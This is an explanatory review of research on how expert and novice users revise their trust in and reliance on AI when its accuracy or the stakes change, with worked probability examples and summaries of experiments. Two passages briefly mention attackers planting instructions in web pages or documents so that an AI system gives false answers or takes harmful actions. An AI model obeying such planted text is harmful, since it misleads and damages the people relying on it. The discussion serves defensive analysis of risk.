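# How expert and non-expert users revise their trust in AI when its capabilities or the risks change

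## Trust, reliance, expertise and the kinds of change

People who use an AI system repeatedly have to decide whether to accept its output, check it or disregard it. They base these decisions on how good they think the system is, judging from past use, what colleagues say and the maker's claims. That judgment can become outdated if the system improves or gets worse, a new version replaces it, the same mistake starts to have worse consequences, or someone begins trying to make the system fail. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examined this problem with autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots existed. Others have since studied it with AI that gives advice, answers questions or does whole tasks alone.

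Researchers mean different things by "expert", "trust" and "change", so these terms need defining first. The differences are one reason it is hard to test the common and plausible-sounding belief that experts handle changes in AI's capabilities or risks better than everyone else.

### Trust and reliance

The usual starting point is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed if things go wrong. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) makes this risk a condition for experiments, so participants must stand to lose something by trusting wrongly and must know it. On this view, an online study in which people lose nothing by accepting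 a bad answer measures something other than trust.

Reliance is what people do with a system, whether they accept its output, check it, reject it or let the system act alone. Lee and See describe several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people also rely on AI to save time, to lighten their workload or to explore what the system can do.

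People can also rely on AI despite having little trust in it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company working on a data-science assignment with an AI agent. One of them, a designer, scored lowest on a scale of trust in AI and comfort with delegating to it. That score alone would have suggested that the designer would avoid the agent, but the designer did not know how to do the assignment and used the agent anyway. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," the designer said. "But I need to." The session ended with a notebook 63% complete and a confidence rating of one out of five.

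Miller calls a user's rating of a system *perceived* trust and the choice to rely on it *demonstrated* trust, and wants researchers to measure both. The difference matters when a system changes, because a user can rate it lower after a failure and still accept its answers as before.

### When reliance goes wrong

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. The term now also covers reliance. Over-reliance means accepting output the user should have rejected or checked, and under-reliance means rejecting output the user should have accepted.

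Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found two main ways of measuring over-reliance and under-reliance. The older way compares the AI's advice with the user's final answer, and counts following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. But this counts users as over-reliant even if they would have reached the same wrong answer alone. The newer way asks for the user's own answer before showing the advice, and looks only at cases where the two disagree. It measures how often users who began wrong switched to correct advice, and how often users who began right kept their answer despite wrong advice. This better isolates the effect of the advice, but it forces users to think each case through first, which busy people at work may well not do.

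A cruder test compares a user's overall acceptance rate with the system's accuracy. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy as one of several signs of excessive reliance. This is a reasonable warning sign, but passing the test is weak evidence of appropriate reliance. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a user accepts 90 of its outputs at random, the two rates match, yet on average the user accepts nine of the ten errors and rejects nine correct outputs.

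Two tendencies can lead to these mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*, it leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong guidance. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues' example of this aversion is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

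Kahn and colleagues argue that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but that a person can be free of the bias without being averse. The two are therefore not opposite ends of one scale, on their account. Automation bias also differs from over-reliance because it involves ignoring contrary evidence. A novice who accepts a wrong answer without having any evidence against it has over-relied but has not shown automation bias.

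### How the system can change

A system's reliability is the share of cases in which it is right. For example, a hospital chatbot that correctly answers 90 of every 100 staff questions about drug doses is 90% reliable.

The AI's accuracy may improve, say to 97%, in which case much of the work of a pharmacist who still checks every answer becomes unnecessary. Or it may decline to 75%, and a user who keeps habits that were sensible last month will miss more than twice as many errors. In both cases, the user's trust becomes miscalibrated even though their behavior hasn't changed.

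Silent degradation is a decline that comes without a warning, such as a notice from the maker, an error message or obviously nonsensical answers. For example, the drug database behind the chatbot might stop updating while the answers keep the same layout and assured tone. The user can find out only by already knowing the right dose, looking it up, or seeing what happens to the patient. Much simpler machines have also failed without their users noticing. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

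The hardest change to notice is one in which a system makes different errors but its average accuracy stays the same. The chatbot still gets 90 in 100 answers right, but its errors used to be about rare drugs and are now about doses for children. A nurse who has learned to double-check the answers about rare drugs is checking the wrong ones. The nurse still judges the chatbot's overall accuracy correctly but has an outdated idea of where it fails.

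Lee and See call trust *functionally specific* when it distinguishes between the parts or functions of a system, and *temporally specific* when it follows changes from moment to moment and not just over the long run. Users need temporal specificity to respond to a decline in performance and functional specificity to respond to a new pattern of errors. A user with only a general level of trust in the system cannot register the new pattern. Researchers who ask participants for one trust rating would also miss the right response to such a change, because it would leave the rating the same.

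Outside the laboratory, these changes rarely happen one at a time. A new version may perform better on average but worse at a particular task, without any notice to users of either change.

### How the risk can change

The situation can also change while the system stays the same. In the simplest case, errors have more serious consequences, as when a chatbot's answer is used for a prescription instead of a practice quiz. Another designer in the study by Ma and colleagues said of an ill-defined task that they were personally responsible for and whose result had to go to leadership, "I would not just one-shot it", meaning hand the whole task to the agent in a single request. The designer would delegate less because of what a mistake would mean, even though the agent is no less able.

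So a person can be right to rely less on a system without thinking any worse of it. Lee and See's definition of trust includes the person's exposure, so one could reasonably say that trust has fallen here too, but this blurs the difference between how often the system is right and how much harm an error does. These are separate estimates, and a user may update one and forget the other. How far reliance should then change depends on how the effort of checking compares with the harm from a missed error.

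The other change in risk is that an adversary begins to cause errors. Someone might plant instructions in a web page or document that the system will read, so that it gives a false answer or takes a harmful action. A successful attack lowers reliability, so this change overlaps with an ordinary decline, but there are two reasons to treat it separately. First, unlike ordinary errors, those caused by an attacker are aimed at the cases where they do the most damage, so a long clean record is much weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Second, the danger can be real before any error has appeared, so the user has no experience to learn from.

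### Who counts as an expert

Take a senior radiologist, 25 years into reading mammograms, whose hospital has just brought in a general-purpose chatbot. Is this person an expert user?

| Kind of expertise | What it means | The radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | Skill in the task itself | Outstanding on mammograms, ordinary on billing rules |
| AI knowledge | Understanding of how AI systems work and fail | Possibly slight; may not know that a chatbot can invent a reference |
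| Tool experience | Amount of past use of this particular system | None, even after years with software that marks suspicious areas on scans |
| Self-rated expertise | How skilled the person believes they are | Unknown until somebody asks, and possibly wrong |

For a first-year trainee who has used the chatbot every day since medical school, the column would be nearly reversed. Whether the radiologist or the trainee is more likely to notice a change depends on what changes. If the chatbot starts to misdescribe mammograms, the radiologist will probably see it at once. If its answers become a little vaguer than they were in spring, the trainee is more likely to notice. If it begins to invent references, 25 years of reading scans won't help the radiologist notice without looking one up.

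*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, noted that many studies sort people into "domain experts" and "lay users" without accounting for what they know about AI. It also noted that laypeople recruited online sometimes stand in for judges and radiologists. This practice has continued, with novices as participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

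Studies that compare experts with others define expertise differently. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of 9,000 adults, defines it as background knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues compare cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets have had both military training and some instruction in AI, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about investing, classes people as high-expertise if they described their own experience as advanced or expert. Ma and colleagues average 28 survey items into one score for expertise in data science. The items cover years of practice, confidence in one's own skill, and how often the person does such work with AI, so the score mixes domain expertise with self-rating and experience of AI tools.

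Self-ratings of expertise deserve the most suspicion because they are so often treated as measures of actual expertise. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* that people with higher AI literacy were more confident, and less accurate, about how well they had done with ChatGPT's help. But the study measured literacy with a questionnaire on which people rate themselves, and later work suggests that such ratings may be a poor measure of what people know. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan both a self-rating scale and a multiple-choice test of AI literacy. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The teachers answered a different questionnaire, so this is not a direct check on the earlier result, but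 the safer reading of that result is that people who *believe* they understand AI judge their own work with it less well.

### What it would take for experts to recalibrate better

Recalibration means revising trust or reliance after the system or the risk has changed. Evidence about calibration at a single moment doesn't establish who recalibrates well, because a person can be well calibrated to the current system and still be slow to notice when it changes. Kahn and colleagues conclude from one survey, with a median length of 12 minutes, that their cadets are better calibrated than the public. They may be right, but that doesn't establish that the cadets are also better at recalibrating.

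The claim about experts holds only if they do better than non-experts at several separate steps, the first of which is noticing the change. Domain expertise should help with this because it lets a person recognise a wrong answer unaided. Experience with the tool should also help, because the person remembers what normal output looks like. But people might equally learn to stop checking after a long run of good results.

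Next, users must revise their estimate by the right amount. One obvious error can lead a user to stop trusting a system that is still right 19 times in 20, while another user may dismiss a real, sharp drop in accuracy as bad luck. Lee and See use the term *resolution* for how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; when resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. When the risk changes, users need to revise their estimate of how much harm an error would do or how likely an attack is, but their estimate of reliability may still be accurate.

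Users must then act on the new estimate, but deadlines, habit or fear of blame can make this harder. Interviews and further analyses in *Algorithm Augmented Work*, a paper in Organization Science, suggest that the most experienced workers were best able to complement an algorithmic tool, but rejected its advice because they felt more accountable for the possible consequences.

People can also appear to revise their trust when they are only following a fixed habit. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that novices rely heavily on AI advice while experts tend to dismiss it. If the system gets worse, an expert who never listened to it makes few mistakes and looks alert, while the novice looks gullible. If the system gets better, the same expert looks stubborn, but has not revised anything in either case.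 To tell recalibration from a fixed habit, a researcher has to change the system or the stakes by a known amount, preferably in both directions, and compare what the same people do before and after.

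## How much a user should change

To judge whether a user revised their trust too much or too little, we need some idea of the right amount. That depends on how the user should estimate the AI's reliability from what they have seen, and how they should act on that estimate. Simple mathematics can address both questions. The worked examples use illustrative numbers, not measurements.

### Estimating reliability

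The simplest way to estimate an AI's reliability is to count its right and wrong answers. Suppose a long-time user of the hospital's dose chatbot has seen 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and a newcomer has seen 9 right and 1 wrong. Both should estimate its reliability at 90%, but the long-time user has more evidence for that estimate. Statisticians represent such estimates with a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible reliabilities from 0 to 1. Two numbers determine its shape, here the counts of right and wrong answers. Its mean is the share of answers that were right, and it gets narrower as answers accumulate. Its standard deviation, a common measure of uncertainty, is about 4 percentage points for the long-time user and 9 for the newcomer.

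The chatbot's reliability then falls to 70% without notice. Each user sees 20 more answers, 14 right and 6 wrong, and adds them to the earlier counts. The long-time user now has 59 successes in 70 cases, or 84%, and the newcomer has 23 in 30, or 77%. The newcomer's estimate is closer to the truth only because there was less old evidence to outweigh. If the chatbot stayed at 70%, the newcomer's estimate would reach 75% about 30 answers after the drop, and the long-time user's after about 150.

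The same rule can be written as a step taken after each answer, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n* is the number of cases already counted:

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (*n* + 1)

A user with 10 cases moves one eleventh of the way towards each new outcome, and a user with 50 moves one fifty-first.

These shrinking steps are right for a stable system. A chatbot that is still 90% reliable will, by chance alone, make six or more errors in about one of every 90 sets of 20 answers. In that case, the old cases are as informative as the new ones, and a user who discards them gets a noisier estimate. But if the chatbot has changed, the old cases reflect its past reliability. Simple counting cannot allow for this because it assumes that reliability stays the same across all cases.

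One remedy is to give old evidence less weight. If the long-time user halves it, the earlier record counts as 22.5 successes and 2.5 failures, and the new estimate is 36.5 out of 45, or 81%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tried more drastic versions to predict users' trust ratings, including the AI's accuracy over the last five interactions and a running average that gives older outcomes less weight. But discounting old evidence also makes the estimate noisier. If a system's accuracy stayed at 90%, its score over five cases would be 100% about 59% of the time and 60% or less about 8% of the time, so a user who relied on that score would keep reacting to changes that had not happened.

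A better approach is to ask how likely a change was in the first place. Suppose the long-time user had thought there was a one-in-20 chance that the chatbot's accuracy would drop from 90% to 70% before it gave these 20 answers. Six errors in 20 are about 22 times as likely at 70% as at 90%, so the user should now think it slightly more likely than not that the drop has happened. Given the same evidence, someone with good reason to expect changes should therefore revise their trust faster than someone without. Knowing about AI could help if it gives people a realistic idea of how often these systems change.

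### Models of how trust moves

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) fits a model of this kind to data from 39 people. They steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with help from an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model treats trust as a Beta distribution but lets successes and failures add different amounts to the counts. For most participants, failures added more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error in predicting a person's trust was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

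Unequal weights have a lasting effect. If *r* is the system's reliability and a success and a failure add *w*ₛ and *w*𝒻 to the counts, trust in the model eventually settles at

*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*𝒻)

With weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, which Guo and Yang use in an illustration, trust settles at 78% for a system that is 90% reliable and at 48% for one that is 70% reliable. Such a user would underrate a good system but respond strongly to a decline. (A trust rating is not quite an estimate of reliability, so a rating of 78 is not necessarily a mistake.)

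Guo and Yang's model did not fit "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, or "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the detector did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fitted a Beta model to each participant and also found three types. If the detector's performance fell far enough, a disbeliever would look well calibrated without having learned anything. The larger limitation is that Guo and Yang assume the system's ability stays constant, so their model describes how people settle on a view of a stable machine. Experiments with changing reliability are needed to find out whether it still holds after a change.

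*Learning to Trust* (2026) used a rule better suited to change, the Rescorla–Wagner rule from research on conditioning. After every trial, its model adjusts a person's baseline trust in an AI and the weight they give to the AI's stated confidence. The step size does not shrink as cases accumulate, so a person who learns this way never fully settles on a level of trust. This is a weakness when the AI is stable but helps when it changes.

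People also change their trust in response to things that carry no extra information about the system. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with a decision aid's recommendation. Trust fell further after an aid's error if the person's final answer was also wrong, and rose further after a correct recommendation if the person had been wrong alone. There was weaker evidence that trust fell further after an error if the person had been right alone. Given this pattern, skilled people would end up trusting the same aid less than unskilled people, because they are more often right without it.

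*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with the Beta standard. Its 240 participants each did 10 trials of grammar checking, 10 of travel planning and 10 of questions about images, with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. After every trial, participants saw whether the AI had been right and stated how likely it was to be right next time.

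To work out how far each person should revise their first estimate, the researchers needed to know how firmly the person held it. Before each task, they asked what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 80% and says they would drop to 73% after one error is behaving as if they had already seen about 10 cases, since 8 successes in 11 is 73%. The benchmark is therefore based largely on people's predictions of how their own estimates would change. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark implied.

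They also carried beliefs from task to task. When a person's belief about the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because an AI that is good at one thing is often somewhat better than average at another. Some carry-over is therefore reasonable, and how much depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated.

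The "half as far" result is an average over belief reports that moved after feedback and reports that did not. In a reanalysis, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers found that 67.3% of reports did not move. Among those that did, the response was about 95% of the benchmark, compared with 49% across all reports, though excluding the reports that did not move is bound to raise the figure. People who never moved on any of the 30 trials ended up about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for the rest.

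A user can also be correct to report the same trust as before. After one more right answer, the long-time user of the dose chatbot should go from 90% to 90.2%, a change too small to bother entering on a 100-point slider. Biswas and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish a belief that stayed fixed from one that moved too little to report. This affects any comparison of experts with novices, because the more cases a person has seen, the less they should change their estimate after each new one, and the more they will look as if they have stopped learning.

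Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, doubt that people calculate like this. They modelled 245 people as moving between three hidden levels of trust. This model predicted more accurately when people would accept advice than one in which they weighed costs and benefits using the AI's past accuracy, giving older cases less weight. So the Beta rule is better as a standard for judging users than as a description of how they think.

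### Deciding whether to check

A user who has an estimate still has to decide what to do with it. Let *a* be the system's reliability, *d* the chance that checking catches an error if there is one, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* the cost of a check in the same units as *L*. On average a check prevents a loss of (1 − *a*) × *d* × *L*, so it is worth making when

(1 − *a*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

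Suppose an expert catches 90% of errors at a cost of 2 per check, and a non-expert catches 30% at a cost of 5.

| Reliability and loss | Average loss an expert's check prevents (cost 2) | Average loss a non-expert's check prevents (cost 5) | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.90, *L* = 100 | 9 | 3 | Only the expert |
| *a* = 0.98, *L* = 100 | 1.8 | 0.6 | Neither |
| *a* = 0.98, *L* = 1,000 | 18 | 6 | Both |

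Experts and non-experts can therefore revise differently and both be right. With a loss of 100, the expert should check whenever reliability is below about 98%, and the non-expert only when it is below about 83%. If the system improves from 90% to 98%, the expert should stop checking and the non-expert should continue not to check. If it declines from 90% to 80%, the non-expert should start checking and the expert should keep checking. A researcher who judged recalibration by whether behavior changed would credit only the expert in the first case and only the non-expert in the second.

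An output can be unsafe to use even when checking it is not worthwhile. At 90% reliability, the non-expert loses 10 per case on average by accepting everything, and would lose 12 by checking everything (5 for the check and 7 for the errors that slip through). *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes a third option, working without the AI, which is better if the person's own effort and mistakes would add up to a loss of less than 10. Passing the case to an expert is another option.

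Higher stakes are a reason to rely less on an AI only when the user has something safer to do instead. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some lost 5 points for a wrong answer and others lost 20. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting the AI's advice meant choosing the other one. A participant who wanted the most points should therefore have accepted the advice whenever it was more likely right than wrong, whatever the penalty.

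The rule treats a check as all or nothing, but people also choose how long to spend checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error grows with time, but with diminishing returns. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if nobody catches it. Checking saves time on average only if the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), about 0.85%. For someone who needs 20 minutes to find the same error, the threshold would be about 3.4%.

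Lijo's model also estimates how much time a user loses by failing to notice a change. If the error rate rises from 1% to 10% and the user goes on checking as if it were 1%, they spend about 12 fewer minutes per task than they should. The extra errors that get through waste more time than this saves, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Missing an improvement from 10% to 1% loses only about 7 minutes. The exact figures depend on the assumed search curve, but if they are roughly right, people have a good reason to react more strongly to failures than to successes, even if this makes their estimates of reliability too low. Lijo tested the basic prediction on AI reviewers rather than people. When the reviewer worked from an error rate that was a tenth of the true one, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it worked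 from the true rate.

Justifying a decision to stop checking drafts altogether takes far more evidence than most users have. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, a user would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Finding no errors in 50 drafts is still compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

A user who stops checking may miss errors and also stops adding to the counts behind the estimate, a problem the simple rule leaves out. Under that rule, both users in the second row of the table should stop checking, and if the system then declined silently, neither might find out until an error did some damage. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, makes the similar point that as errors become rare, checking does less to catch them and more to keep the user's trust calibrated. An occasional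 check can thus be worthwhile even when the rule would not justify it for that one case, especially for the expert, who checks with less effort and learns more.

Real users seem to respond to these quantities. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with the AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more prominent. These results support the direction of the rule, but they don't show that people adjust by the right amount.

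An adversary can lower *a* and *d* together. Take the non-expert in the last row of the table, whose check prevents a loss of 6. Suppose an attacker plants errors that look correct, so that reliability falls from 98% to 95% and the chance of catching an error falls from 30% to 5%. The average loss from accepting everything rises from 20 to 50, but a check now prevents a loss of only 2.5, so it is no longer worth the 5 it takes. For an expert whose *d* also fell to 5%, checking would still be barely worthwhile, but it would leave an average loss of 47.5. It may be better to narrow the task, for example by keeping the system away from untrusted documents or not letting it make payments. Cutting the possible loss from 1,000 to 100 would reduce the average loss from 50 to 5 without anyone having to spot an error.

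### Measuring reliance

Studies rarely measure *a*, *d*, *L* and *c* directly. They use a few simpler measures, which can lead to different conclusions about the same user.

Trust ratings are the easiest to collect, and they can track a person's view from trial to trial. But a change in rating means little unless the researcher knows how good the system was, so Miller wants experimenters to vary its trustworthiness deliberately. Ratings also have the problem of the unmoved slider, and they don't record what the person would do.

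A common behavioral measure is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which people replace their first answer with the AI's. It is hard to compare between experts and novices, because the two groups disagree with the AI about different cases. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the user's. When an expert who is right 95% of the time disagrees with the AI, the AI is right in only 32% of cases. When a novice who is right 60% of the time disagrees, the AI is right in 86%. If the AI's reliability falls to 70%, these figures become 11% and 61%. Without other information, the expert should never switch and the novice should always switch, both before and after the decline, so an unchanged switch fraction might be right for both.

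For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first says 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Unlike the distance between the final answer and the advice, this measure distinguishes people who moved a long way toward the model's prediction from people who started near it, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains. But the formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and can give extreme values when the two are close. Researchers often change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, as *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) did in a study of financial advice. This hides anyone who moved away from the advice, as a user who suspected manipulation might. The weight also does not depend on whether the advice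 was good.

Changes in confidence can show that advice influenced a person even when the advice agreed with their first answer. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) took the average change in people's confidence after an advisor agreed with them and subtracted the average change after the advisor disagreed. A large difference shows that the advice influenced the person, even if they never changed an answer, but it doesn't show whether the advice should have influenced them.

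Signal detection analysis compares how often people rely on the AI when it is right (the hit rate) with how often they rely on it when it is wrong (the false-alarm rate). In *Learning to Trust*, hits rose and false alarms fell as people gained experience, so they were learning which answers to accept. By contrast, a user might go from accepting 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones to accepting 85% and 45%. The standard index of sensitivity rises only from 1.12 to 1.16, so this user has become more cautious but scarcely better at telling good answers from bad. The method needs many errors, however, and a system that is 98% reliable makes only two in every 100 cases. The two rates also do not reflect how serious each error was.

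*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splits the shortfall in two. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI's help. The participants relied on the AI too much, but nearly all of their loss came from accepting its answers to the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would have done little good. In another experiment they reanalysed, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten their results in every condition.

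All of these measures suit a system that gives one answer for a person to accept or reject. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that people use chatbots over many turns, keep one paragraph and rewrite the next, and often ask questions that have no agreed answer. It suggests measuring how much of the output survives into the final work, and whether people open the sources or ask follow-up questions. Records of checking would be especially useful for studying change, because a user who starts to check more but finds nothing wrong will accept the same answers as before, and measures of acceptance would not show that the user had reacted.

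## Learning from experience that a system has improved or worsened

Yang and colleagues noted in 2021 that most research on trust in automation had measured trust once, usually with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. The experiments described here changed a system's reliability by known amounts, and most asked people repeatedly how much they trusted it. Most participants were students or people recruited online, with no special skill in the task, so their results give a baseline for judging whether experts revise their trust better.

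### An aid that changes over 300 trials

In 2024, researchers at Dalhousie University published an experiment in which 98 people judged whether images made up of small squares contained more blue or more orange. The split was always 51 to 49, and each image stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds. An automated aid recommended an answer before each image appeared. For one group, the aid was right in 50% of the first 50 trials and improved by 10 percentage points every 50 trials until it made no errors. For the other group, its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in the same steps. The participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary, but not when or in which direction, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. Every 10 trials, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they could trust the aid.

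Trust in the aid that got worse fell after a delay. Trust in the aid that improved also fell, and it did not rise even in the last 50 trials, when every recommendation was correct.

The researchers then recruited another 49 people and started the aid at 70% reliability. It reached 100% in the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that for trust to grow as an aid improves, the aid should be about 70% reliable when people first use it. That figure is tentative because the new group was recruited later, not randomly assigned, and spent half the experiment with a perfect aid. The new group also gave lower trust ratings in the first block than the group whose aid was then no better than chance, which left its ratings more room to rise.

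Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured reliance directly in a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Participants answered first, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers recruited 139 online workers and dropped those whose unaided answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, which left 80. Trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid declined. With each block, however, people switched to the aid's answer in about 2 percentage points more of their disagreements with it if it was improving, and in about 3 points fewer if it was declining. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Over the six blocks, the trends add up to changes of roughly 10 and 15 points, while the aid's reliability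 changed by 50 points.

Reliance changed a little while stated trust did not, which is good evidence that one can change without the other but weaker evidence that anyone noticed the change in the aid. Disagreement with an aid that is guessing gives no information about who is right, whereas a person who disagrees with a perfect aid is always wrong. If people feel less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, someone who switches whenever they are unsure will therefore switch in a larger share of disagreements as the aid improves, even if they have formed no view of the aid.

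Accuracy is even less informative about learning. In both of these experiments, participants' accuracy with the aid followed the aid's reliability when it moved between 50% and 100%. The researchers reasonably took this as a sign that people were relying on the aid. But suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and accepts the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, however reliable it is. That person's final accuracy will rise from 60% with a 50% reliable aid to 85% with a perfect one, entirely because the aid is better.

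### What people can see without the right answers

Someone who never learns the right answers can judge an aid mainly by how often it agrees with them. If *p* is the person's own accuracy, *a* is the aid's reliability, there are two possible answers and the errors are unrelated, the two agree in this share of cases:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an aid that guesses at random in 50% of cases and with a perfect aid in 70%. Each 10-point improvement in the aid's accuracy therefore raises agreement by only 4 points, or two trials in a block of 50. For a person who is right 95% of the time, the same improvement raises agreement by 9 points. The larger shift is easier to notice, which is one way domain expertise could help people detect that a system has changed.

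The Dalhousie researchers found what looks like a similar pattern in both parts of their first experiment, where trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability. They suggest that confident people may have felt better able to assess the aid. The researchers measured confidence with a slider, and without feedback the participants had little idea how good they were, so the result doesn't show how expertise affects trust. The finding is also a correlation, so it can't show that raising someone's confidence would improve their calibration. It does count against the older assumption that confident people ignore the aid.

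Poor visibility can explain why trust changed so little in the follow-up, but not why trust in the improving aid fell in the first experiment, since that aid should have looked slightly better over time.

### Adding feedback

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the colour task with 80 online workers and gave the correct answer after every trial, so that people could see the aid's errors. Trust still stayed near the level set in the first block, although the researchers had expected it to follow reliability. People who began with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout the experiment than people who began with the guessing one, even though by the end the first group's aid was guessing and the second group's was perfect. Participants' accuracy again followed the aid's reliability, more strongly in the group whose aid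 declined.

An older experiment with feedback found nearly the opposite. In *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017), 21 people inspected simulated drinking glasses with a warning light as an aid. They could not see each glass before deciding, but they saw its true condition afterwards. They used four aids for 30 trials each. The first was always right, and the others, in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Trust took up to about 25 trials to settle. In the last five trials with each aid, average trust tracked the aid's accuracy almost perfectly.

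Several differences could explain this conflict. Yu and colleagues told participants that each block used a new aid, which gave them a good reason to set aside what they had learned about the last one. The Dalhousie study used the same aid throughout. The glass inspectors also had only the warning light to judge by, so they had more reason to study it. They also rated their trust after every trial.

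In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), students classified ships with automated advice and saw the correct answer each time. In one experiment, the advice alternated between 95% and 55% reliability every 40 ships. In another, it began at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, and then returned to 90%. Nobody warned the students about these changes. Their estimates of the advice's reliability moved towards the true level but lagged behind it, and a period of poor advice lowered their later estimates even after the advice had recovered.

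The wording of the question may matter. Hutchinson and colleagues asked participants for the probability that the next recommendation would be correct, while the Dalhousie participants rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated system". Unlike the probability, that rating has no right answer, so a person could notice that the aid had improved and still see no reason to change their rating. This is a guess, because none of these experiments put both questions to the same people during the same change.

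Researchers later fitted several learning rules to the estimates of 240 people from the ship-classification experiments. The rule that fit best overall assumes that a person keeps two estimates, one that changes slowly and one that responds strongly to the latest outcomes, and uses the fast one when the two differ greatly. Beta updating, which gives old and new cases equal weight, best described no more than 9% of the clearly classifiable participants in any condition. This suggests that models built for stable systems do not work well for changing ones.

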